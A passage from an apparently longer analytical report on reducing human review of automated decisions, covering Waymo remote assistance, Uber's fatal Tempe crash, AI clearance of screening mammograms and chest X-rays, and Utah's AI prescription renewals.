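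A wrong "No" was also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting. An operator could allow for this by having a second worker confirm any "No", which would add a few seconds.

The question was part of a longer-running problem with Waymos passing school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had opened an inquiry into the problem in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman expected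 the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause as of the preliminary account in March 2026.

These errors became known mainly because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Koopman notes that reports of such errors in Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi make one.

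### Markey's inquiry and the missing numbers

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene and how often this changes what the vehicle does. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's reason was that the numbers would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility added that companies measure these things differently, so comparisons could mislead. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but not to tracking one company over time. Motional came closest to answering, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. Without the totals, though, these shares don't show whether its vehicles ask for help more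 or less often than before.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using workers abroad who have no US driving licence, and for the slower connection to them. It raised both as possible explanations for the Austin error, but they seem unlikely because the worker involved was in Michigan.

Outsiders can't tell from request counts alone whether a company has changed its escalation threshold. Suppose a fleet used to send 100 requests a day and now sends 50. If the software has learned to handle the other 50 situations, it may make no more mistakes than before. If the company instead lowered the confidence a car needs to proceed without asking, and the cars are wrong in 4% of those 50 situations, they make two more mistakes a day. In either case the company can truthfully report that requests have halved. Requests per mile would also fall if the fleet drove more miles on easy roads.

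To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to review a random sample of the situations the cars handled without asking. Crash statistics can't replace that review. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over its first 127 million miles, which is impressive evidence about the whole service, including remote staff. But most wrong decisions don't end in a crash, as in Austin, and the total doesn't show what any single check contributed.

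California's reporting rules reveal little about remote requests either. They cover only stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help, so a request that a worker answers in ten seconds isn't counted. Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. It first refused to give the number of stops in the power cut, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released it three weeks later. It also warned the regulator that nobody can be sure the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop. Without such a review, nobody can be sure the checks at dark traffic lights were necessary either.

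When robotaxis ask remote staff fewer questions, they can also produce fewer labelled cases, as with the automated raters. Motional wrote that plans reviewed by its remote staff can become training data, which should reduce the need for help over time.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is preparing a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

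### The Uber crash in Tempe

The public knows the settings of one company, Uber, in detail because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its full report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but, by design, took no action for one second.

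Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression", because the software raised false alarms that could have made the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard and the person in the driver's seat time to take over. At that speed, the car covered about 19 metres in a second. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound a warning and begin to slow down gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

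The design made the person in the car the main protection against a missed hazard. Yet in autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The operator that night was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that removing the second person had made the poor supervision more harmful.

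The pause was a fixed length of time, and the cut in crew was a staffing decision. Uber based neither on a measured chance that the car was wrong. It removed the pause after the crash and put two people in each car again when it resumed testing.

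## Screening mammograms cleared without a radiologist

Breast screening programmes can measure what a radiologist contributes before they remove one, whereas Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one without measuring what the second person contributed. In most of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so researchers can run software alongside them and count the cancers that each would have missed.

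### Double reading

The two radiologists read the images independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes what happens next in Germany. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. Some programmes ask a third reader to settle disagreements. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading.

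Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, puts the share of normal mammograms at about 97%, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Software could clear the exams that are almost certainly normal so that radiologists don't have to read them, but it misses more cancers as it clears more exams. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* tested software that scores exams from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. Clearing scores of 1 and 2 removed 17% of the reading and missed 1% of the cancers, while clearing every score up to 5 removed 47% and missed 7%.

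### The AITIC trial

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a higher cut-off on new patients in the AITIC trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial covered 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine screening in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. A commercial program called Transpara scored every exam from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

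Two radiologists also read every exam in the usual way, without the software, so no woman went without a radiologist. This paired design lets researchers estimate the effects of clearing exams without a radiologist and compare the two strategies on the same women. It also means that every cleared exam has a human label.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main counts.

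| Result | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, the share of exams that the software cleared. Workload is measured here in readings, not hours, and the remaining exams probably take longer than average. Cancer detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), according to the abstract in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%).

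The noninferiority trial tested whether the AI strategy was worse than the old one by more than a set relative margin of 5%. The AI strategy met this margin for cancer detection, where it was also significantly better. It did not meet the margin for recalls, since even the low end of the interval for the increase was above 5%. Based on the rates, the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

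### Clearing exams and helping radiologists

The AI strategy removed radiologists from the low-risk exams and gave them software support on the others. The paired design makes it possible to separate the effects of these two changes. Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and 11 of those were in exams that the software had cleared. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed.

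| Exams | Number of exams | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 7 | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| Scores 8 to 10 | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| All | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

Clearing the low-risk exams therefore missed 11 cancers, and the supported reading of the other exams found 41 more than before. If the programme had cleared the same exams without giving radiologists support, it would have found 187 cancers, 6% fewer than before. If it had given them support and kept reading every exam, it might have found as many as 239, provided they still spotted the 11 with a low score displayed beside the images. The rise in recalls also comes entirely from the supported reading, because women whose exams the software clears are not recalled.

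The higher detection rate does not show that clearance is harmless. The case for clearance is that radiologists had to make 39,834 readings of the low-risk exams to find those 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer, compared with about 120 per cancer found by standard reading of the other exams. A programme short of radiologists might save more lives by using that time elsewhere, such as on faster follow-up tests.

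ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) makes a more flattering comparison. The company, which makes Transpara, sets the 11 cancers missed among exams its software cleared against all 54 missed without the software. Counting all the misses gives 24 with the software and 54 without it, which is still a clear advantage for the AI strategy. The company also reports that 91% of the missed cancers, apparently ten of the 11, were visible to only one of the two standard readers.

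The results differed by type of imaging. The trial used ordinary digital mammography for 17,333 women and digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, for 13,968. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, women were assigned to machines by chance, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the different results.

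| Result of the AI strategy | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Change in workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Little change |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Little change |
| Cancers in cleared exams | 2 | 9 |

Among the women who had digital mammography, an increase of 1.6 per 1,000 is about 28 more cancers detected, which leaves a net gain of only about two in tomosynthesis. Clearance without a radiologist missed nine cancers in the tomosynthesis group, so supported reading must have found about 11 more, and the total stayed stable because the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

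### Cancers the trial could not count

The total number of cancers detected gives every cancer equal weight. The AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and 10.1% more invasive cancers. Some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the woman, so the total may overstate the benefit of the extra detections.

The usual way to check whether screening catches dangerous cancers in time is to count interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. A lower rate suggests that it does. This check doesn't work with the paired design because each woman had both kinds of reading, so a cancer that either strategy found could not become an interval cancer.

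The Swedish MASAI trial compared interval cancers in separate groups of women. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Because at least one radiologist still read every exam, the trial is good evidence for using AI to support radiologists but little evidence about clearing exams without one. The trial's first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

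A paired trial also counts a cleared cancer as a miss only if radiologists found it, so a low-risk group contains more cancer than the trial reports. In the sample studied in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the software gave scores of 1 to 7 to 26 of 949 cancers found at screening and to 109 of 305 interval cancers. Radiologists had read those 109 exams without finding the cancer, and some of the tumours may not have been visible yet, so clearing the exams would not have added to the misses.

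### "Low risk" compared with "confident"

Transpara's score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely the software is to be wrong. If the system is calibrated, the two probabilities are the same for a verdict of "normal", since that verdict is wrong only if the woman has cancer. A woman with a 0.1% chance of cancer therefore has a 0.1% chance that her "normal" verdict is wrong. The probabilities differ at the high end of the scale, where a 98% chance of cancer means that a verdict of "cancer" has only a 2% chance of being wrong.

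Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands built a system around this distinction in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). Their software finds suspicious regions, estimates the probability of cancer in each, and combines the results into a score for the whole exam. It also calculates an uncertainty value, the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, entropy is

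−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The uncertainty is 1 when *p* is 50%, 0.47 when *p* is 10% or 90%, and 0.14 when *p* is 2% or 98%. If the uncertainty is above a cut-off, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise, the software alone clears the exam if the cancer score is below the recall threshold, or recalls the woman if the score is above it.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman with breast cancer whose exam scored 44, low enough for the software to classify it as normal. The uncertainty was 0.98, so the exam would have gone to radiologists, both of whom had detected the cancer. A rule based only on the recall threshold would have cleared her exam.

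The researchers used 41,469 Dutch exams from 2003 to 2018, choosing the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. The software decided 38% of exams without a radiologist. Detection was 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 with standard double reading, and recalls were 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9. Discrimination between exams with and without cancer was 0.96 when the software's uncertainty was low and 0.87 when it was high. Of the cancers that radiologists had found, the software cleared only one with low uncertainty, a carcinoma in situ that one of the two original readers had also missed.

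Verboom and colleagues also tried using the cancer score alone to decide which exams radiologists should read. Radiologists then had to read 91% of exams to keep detection and recalls at their usual levels. Adding the uncertainty measure reduced this to 62%, raising the automated share from 9% to 38% without improving the cancer predictions. This result, measured on real medical records, shows how better uncertainty estimates can remove human checks.

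The exams that the software decided alone contained 9.8 cancers per 1,000, slightly more than the 8.6 among uncertain exams, because the confident group includes obvious cancers as well as obviously normal breasts. AITIC's cleared group, by contrast, contained about 0.55 known cancers per 1,000. Verboom's system therefore depends on the software recalling the right women, and 19% of all recalls would have happened with no radiologist involved. Verboom suggests that having radiologists review those recalls too may be more acceptable. This would add only four or five exams per 1,000 to their workload, so nearly all of the saving would remain.

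Entropy is a limited safeguard because it is calculated from the same probability it is supposed to check. If the network wrongly gives a tumour a 2% chance of being cancer, the entropy is low and the software clears the exam. Entropy also can't flag a tumour that the software never marks as a suspicious region.

### The French study and the limits of old records

In France, a woman whose first reading is suspicious goes straight to further tests, so the second radiologist sees only exams that the first has called normal or benign, according to RT Medical. In a 2026 French study, software called MammoScreen rated 76.6% of 55,589 exams from 2015 to 2019 as low-risk. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that twelve cancers were found after the first reading, one of them in the low-risk group.

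Murphy describes the software as a first reader, but the matching registry entry in Syfrah (2024) shows that the study evaluated dropping only the second reading, leaving one radiologist to read each exam. On those terms the result is impressive. Second readings found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk exams and 11 in the other 13,000, or one in about 1,200. Interval cancers were also less common in the low-risk group, at 0.47 per 1,000 exams compared with 2.16 per 1,000 in the rest. Even so, about 20 women in the low-risk group had cancers that appeared later, although radiologists had cleared their exams too.

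In both the French and Dutch studies, researchers applied software retrospectively to old exams whose outcomes they already had. Such records can't show how radiologists would behave under the new system. A radiologist who receives only the most suspicious quarter of exams might become more alert or recall too many women. When the software flags an exam that radiologists passed years ago, no follow-up tests from that time can show whether it spotted an early cancer or raised a false alarm. AITIC avoided both problems because radiologists read the higher-risk exams with the software, and the women they recalled had further tests.

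The results from Córdoba are a reason for caution. Before the AITIC trial, researchers there simulated clearance on nearly 16,000 old exams and found that software could remove more than 70% of the reading without reducing sensitivity, according to AuntMinnie. The trial then found 11 cancers in the cleared group. Chance could explain the difference, since 16,000 screening exams contain only about a hundred cancers.

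### Rare misses in a million screens

The Netherlands screens about a million women a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope. If double reading finds six cancers per 1,000 women, it would find about 6,000 in a million. If the cleared exams contained 1% of those cancers, clearing those exams without a radiologist would miss 60. In AITIC, the cleared exams contained 11 of 198 cancers, or 5.6%, which would be about 330 women in a million. With only 11 cases, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 10%, or roughly 180 to 600 women.

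The share of cancers among the cleared exams is much more informative than accuracy. The software would clear about 636,000 of the million exams and be right about 99.95% of the time, but a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time and miss all 6,000 cancers. Clearing 636,000 exams at random would miss about 3,800. Like any average, the share of cancers among cleared exams can hide a group with a higher rate. At the trial's rates, a million tomosynthesis exams would include about 640 cleared cancers, and a million ordinary mammograms about 115.

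Most of these women would be diagnosed later, when symptoms appeared or at their next screening two years on. Other women would gain from the supported reading, which found far more cancers than clearance missed. Whether this makes up for the losses depends on whether the programme could afford software support without the savings from clearance. If it couldn't, the gains and losses should be counted together. Otherwise, the 330 missed cancers should be weighed only against the readings saved.

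A middle option between full clearance and double reading is to have one radiologist read each low-risk exam. If ten of AITIC's 11 missed cancers were visible to only one of the two readers, a single reader would have caught about six. The workload would have fallen by 32% instead of 64%.

### What regulators and screening programmes allow

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. It was the first such approval for mammograms, though chest X-ray software already had one. At least one radiologist must read all remaining exams, according to MedTech Dive. The product grew out of work on uncertainty. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes an earlier Vara system that referred an exam to a radiologist when its confidence was too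 low to rule out cancer.

TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) cites PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, as part of the evidence behind the product. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with Vara's software and 5.7 without it, and with the software they recalled a slightly smaller share of women. But they were still responsible for reviewing the mammograms, so PRAIM, like MASAI, mainly supports using software to help radiologists.

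Certification lets a company sell a product for a given use, but each screening programme decides whether to adopt it. In July 2026 the European Commission guidelines suggested software support for double reading but advised against replacing double reading with one radiologist and AI. They rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. Clearance goes further than replacing one of the two radiologists, because no radiologist reads the cleared exams. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, however, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude from a systematic review that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload without compromising detection.

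National bodies have mostly kept at least one human reader. Italian medical societies recommend letting AI decide whether one or two radiologists read an exam, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in the national breast programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The British EDITH trial plans to include 660,000 women, with a single reader for low-risk exams in one of its three groups. At least one person will read every image, and at least two will make the final decisions, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the US clearance nor the European certificate for Transpara, the program that AITIC tested,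 covers clearing exams without a radiologist.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues want programmes to have automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring before they adopt clearance, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Vara has built a monitoring system that sets each site's threshold and tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, the system can stop clearance at that site and send every exam back to radiologists.

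Such a system could quickly detect a new X-ray machine that changes the scores, but a slow rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. A site the size of Córdoba screens about 17,000 women a year and, under the AI strategy, would find about 125 cancers, a total that chance alone could move by 20 in either direction. Clearance there missed about six cancers a year. If that number doubled, the site would find six fewer cancers, and nobody would notice the drop. Rereading a random 5% of cleared exams would not help a single site much either, because the sample would contain a missed cancer only about once every three years. Across a million screens, the same 5% would contain about 17 missed cancers a year, enough to reveal a doubling. Sites would therefore have to pool their audits and link them to cancer registries to find cancers that radiologists also miss.

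## Chest X-rays reported as normal by software alone

Normally only one radiologist reads a chest X-ray, so if software clears it alone, no radiologist sees it. The doctor who ordered the X-ray may still look at the image, but usually relies on the report. ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European approval to report normal chest X-rays on its own since March 2022. Vara's approval for mammograms came more than four years later.

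### How ChestLink decides

If ChestLink is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality, it writes the final report and no radiologist sees the exam. It leaves every other exam to a radiologist. It never diagnoses a disease alone, whereas Verboom's mammogram system also decided to recall women when its confidence was high.

Oxipit gives two reasons for limiting ChestLink to high-confidence cases. Radiologists often disagree about what an X-ray shows, so the company restricted the software to images that any radiologist would call normal. Radiologists also know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. The certifying body may have had other reasons.

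The second reason also counts against letting software clear normal images. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend the scan.

A hospital introduces ChestLink in stages. Oxipit first runs the software on old images to estimate how many it could clear. ChestLink then drafts reports for radiologists to check, and finally works alone. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports that the software processed more than 500,000 images under supervision before approval, with a sensitivity of 99% (the share of abnormal images it flagged) and no clinically relevant errors. Once ChestLink works alone, the hospital no longer gets human labels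 for the exams it clears.

The clearest examples of use without a radiologist come from health checks in Lithuania, which people need for jobs or driving licences. At the Šeškinės clinic in Vilnius, ChestLink reports about 80% of health-check X-rays, according to Oxipit, and the examining doctor can proceed at once. At a clinic in Kaunas that also uses it for health checks, ChestLink could report only 26% of all chest X-rays, including those of sick patients, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*.

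### The first Danish study

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It would have reported 120 of the normal ones as normal, or 28% of them and 7.8% of all exams. Among outpatients, who are more often healthy, it would have done so for 11.6% of all exams.

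The software would have cleared 130 exams, including ten (about one in 13) with abnormalities it missed. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, only one of the ten was critical, and it showed a faint sign of pneumonia.

ChestLink reached a sensitivity of 99.1% by passing 1,399 of the 1,529 exams to a person, including 309 normal ones. A program that passed on every exam would have had a sensitivity of 100%. The figure therefore doesn't show that the software reads X-rays better than radiologists, although the hospitals' original radiology reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal images. Radiologists would still read the exams that ChestLink passed on, and would presumably miss as many abnormalities in them as before. Clearing the other exams could reduce the total number of misses only if radiologists read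 the remaining ones better. The study supports the more modest conclusion that clearance would have added at most ten misses and saved 130 readings.

### What a looser threshold gains and costs

In their next study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner, Müller and colleagues examined how strict the threshold should be. They used X-rays of 1,961 patients and a different product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, which its maker had not designed for this purpose. The software estimated the probability of each of 85 significant findings, put these estimates on a common scale, and used the highest as the image's score. An operator would clear every image that scored below a chosen threshold.

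The study also used a broader definition of a clearable image, which allowed minor findings of no clinical importance. The first study had counted these as abnormal. The table gives results at four settings, with the numbers of abnormal images calculated from the reported percentages. Hall (2024), in *Could AI Help Mitigate Radiology Workloads for Unremarkable Chest X-Rays?*, reports the last setting.

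| Sensitivity | Normal images cleared (of 730) | Abnormal images cleared (of 1,231) | Share of all exams cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 18.2% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 24 | 20.9% |
| 95.4% | 461 | 57 | 26.4% |

The first relaxation, from 99.9% to 99.0%, gains the most. It clears 165 more normal images and adds 11 misses, or 15 images cleared for each added miss. The step to 98.0% clears only 41 more normal images and adds 12 misses, and the step to 95.4% clears 76 more and adds 33. On these figures, 99.0% looks like a sensible place to stop, although an operator that counted only the readings saved would relax it further.

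RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist had reported it and referred her for a CT scan. The software flagged her X-ray at the 99.0% setting but would have reported it as normal at 98.0%.

Plesner and colleagues then compared the severity of the misses. The original reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal images, so they set the software to miss the same number. A radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the original report.

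| Severity of the miss | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

At the same sensitivity, the software made nearly twice as many critical misses as radiologists. Plesner told AuntMinnie that this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. Software that clears exams alone therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be as safe.

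At 95.4% sensitivity, the software's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level, about 14. Radiologists would still read the exams that the software didn't clear, and their misses there would add to the software's. The total would stay at 14 if the software and the radiologists missed the same images, but it would be 28 if they missed entirely different ones. Equal miss counts therefore don't justify Plesner and colleagues' conclusion that hospitals could in theory have used any stricter setting without making patients less safe.

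Vendors influence this choice through their default settings. A Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, tested one program at the researchers' cautious setting and at the setting its vendor recommended. The cautious setting would have removed 15.1% of the workload, and the vendor's setting would have removed 36.2%. But 19% of the images that the software classified as normal at the cautious setting were not normal by the study's standard, compared with 41% at the vendor's setting.

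The share of X-rays that software can report as normal also depends on who is being X-rayed. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, in which this share ranged from 15% to 99.8%. Whether the patients came from hospitals or the general population explained most of the variation in accuracy.

### The British silent trial

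Both Danish studies used old images. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a newer version of the Annalise software on new X-rays as they came in, for 12 months at five National Health Service (NHS) sites. The trial was "silent", meaning that the software had no effect on anyone's care, so its results could be compared with ordinary radiology reports.

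The software processed 63,083 X-rays of adults and labelled 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal. Its sensitivity was 97%. Its negative predictive value was 94%, meaning that the radiology report agreed with about 11,670 of the "normal" labels and disagreed with about 750. If a hospital had cleared all these exams on the software's label alone, the error among automated cases would have been 6%, assuming the reports were correct.

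Negative predictive value depends heavily on how many patients are ill. The trial's figures imply that about 47% of the X-rays had abnormal reports, so a program that labelled exams "normal" at random would have been right 53% of the time. The trial's 94% is a large improvement on that. When few patients are ill, a high value is as uninformative as high accuracy is in breast screening. One Indian study in Vasilev's review covered about a million X-rays, of which 0.3% were abnormal. According to the review's reconstruction, the software had a negative predictive value of 99.9% but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal images.

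Storey and colleagues then had experts examine the disagreements. In 412 cases, the mistake came from a language-processing program that had sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal. If all of these were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remain and the negative predictive value rises to about 97%. The experts judged 31 of the misses clinically significant. Most involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

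Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 exams. That total includes the four fifths of exams that would have gone to a radiologist anyway. Among the exams the software would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. The NHS took 7.9 million chest X-rays in the year to April 2022. At the trial's rates, software would clear about 1.6 million of them and miss about 3,900 significant findings a year, although many of those patients might come to no harm.

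As in the AITIC trial, abnormalities that both the software and the radiologists overlooked don't count as misses, so the true number is probably higher.

The radiologists' reports had caught the 31 findings that the software missed. The radiologists read about 400 low-risk exams for each significant finding, which takes 20 to 27 hours at three to four minutes an exam, the time that Oxipit gives for a Dutch hospital. Finding an early lung cancer is worth that much time, but the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash and colleagues. Time spent on low-risk exams makes those patients wait longer.

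Storey and colleagues suggest giving the exams labelled normal a lower priority, so that a human would still check them, but later. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, tested a related approach in which software moved abnormal X-rays up the queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that this did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. Reordering the queue also saves no reading time, so a department that is short of radiologists still has a reason to stop reading the exams labelled normal.

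### Why a doctor usually still signs

Few hospitals that could clear X-rays without a radiologist do so. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and has tested its ChestLink software on about 20,000 X-rays. At 99.9% sensitivity, the software could report 15–20% of them. But a doctor still has to validate each result, a requirement Oxipit attributes to Dutch law and the EU's AI Act. In Vilnius, the clinic's funding rules require a radiologist to sign every report, but the patient and the examining doctor act on ChestLink's result immediately, so the signature doesn't provide human review before the result is used.

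In the UK, rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report, and Nash and colleagues conclude that reporting by software alone is currently illegal there. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier British deployment of software from Behold.ai, their employer. The software issued normal reports in about seven seconds. A radiologist then checked every one of those exams, nearly always within 24 hours, so the hospitals still paid for human reading even though the reports were described as autonomous. Of the 930 exams counted as cleared in the analysis, 36 had an abnormality, and the radiologists considered none of these clinically significant. The true rate of significant misses could still be as high as 0.3%, which is consistent with the silent trial.

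Unclear liability gives hospitals another reason to keep the signature. Nash and colleagues write that instructions for radiology software typically make the health professional who uses it responsible for the decision, and it is hard to see how that works when no professional is involved. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. Until courts or legislators settle this, a hospital can't tell how much of the cost of an error it would bear.

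Radiologists in Leiden were sceptical at first about autonomy and liability, and some in Vilnius saw no need for AI. Their resistance in Vilnius faded once the software worked inside the system they already used, and younger radiologists were glad to no longer read routine images. Patients may be harder to persuade, since in a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

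Some hospitals buy the same technology but keep human review. In August 2026 Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), an NHS trust, introduced the current version of the software from the silent trial, now called Harrison.ai CXR, as a decision-support tool. Companies are still investing in autonomous reporting. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April and plans to develop ChestLink further.

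At a strict threshold, the software may save too little time to justify a legal and professional fight. Leiden takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day. Clearing 15–20% of them, at three to four minutes each, would save a doctor 36 to 80 minutes a day, probably less because normal images are quicker to read. The hospital is therefore studying a slightly lower sensitivity, which would clear more exams, and trying to determine how much clinical risk is acceptable.

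Nash and colleagues propose monitoring that risk by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared exams, which would also give them practice with normal images. As with mammograms, radiologists would learn little about the risk from a small sample at one hospital. If the software cleared 20% of Leiden's 23,000 chest X-rays a year, it would miss 11 or 12 significant findings at the silent trial's rate, and a random 5% of the cleared exams would contain fewer than one of them on average.

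## Prescription renewals in Utah without a doctor's review

Most hospitals still need a doctor's signature on a chest X-ray report, even if software could clear the image alone. Utah has suspended the equivalent rules for some prescriptions. On 6 January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. The state set the conditions for reducing human review, whereas in most of the earlier cases the operator decided when to remove it.

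### What the system may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited trial, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. It also agreed not to take action against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, so a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who has never read it. Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene,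 according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

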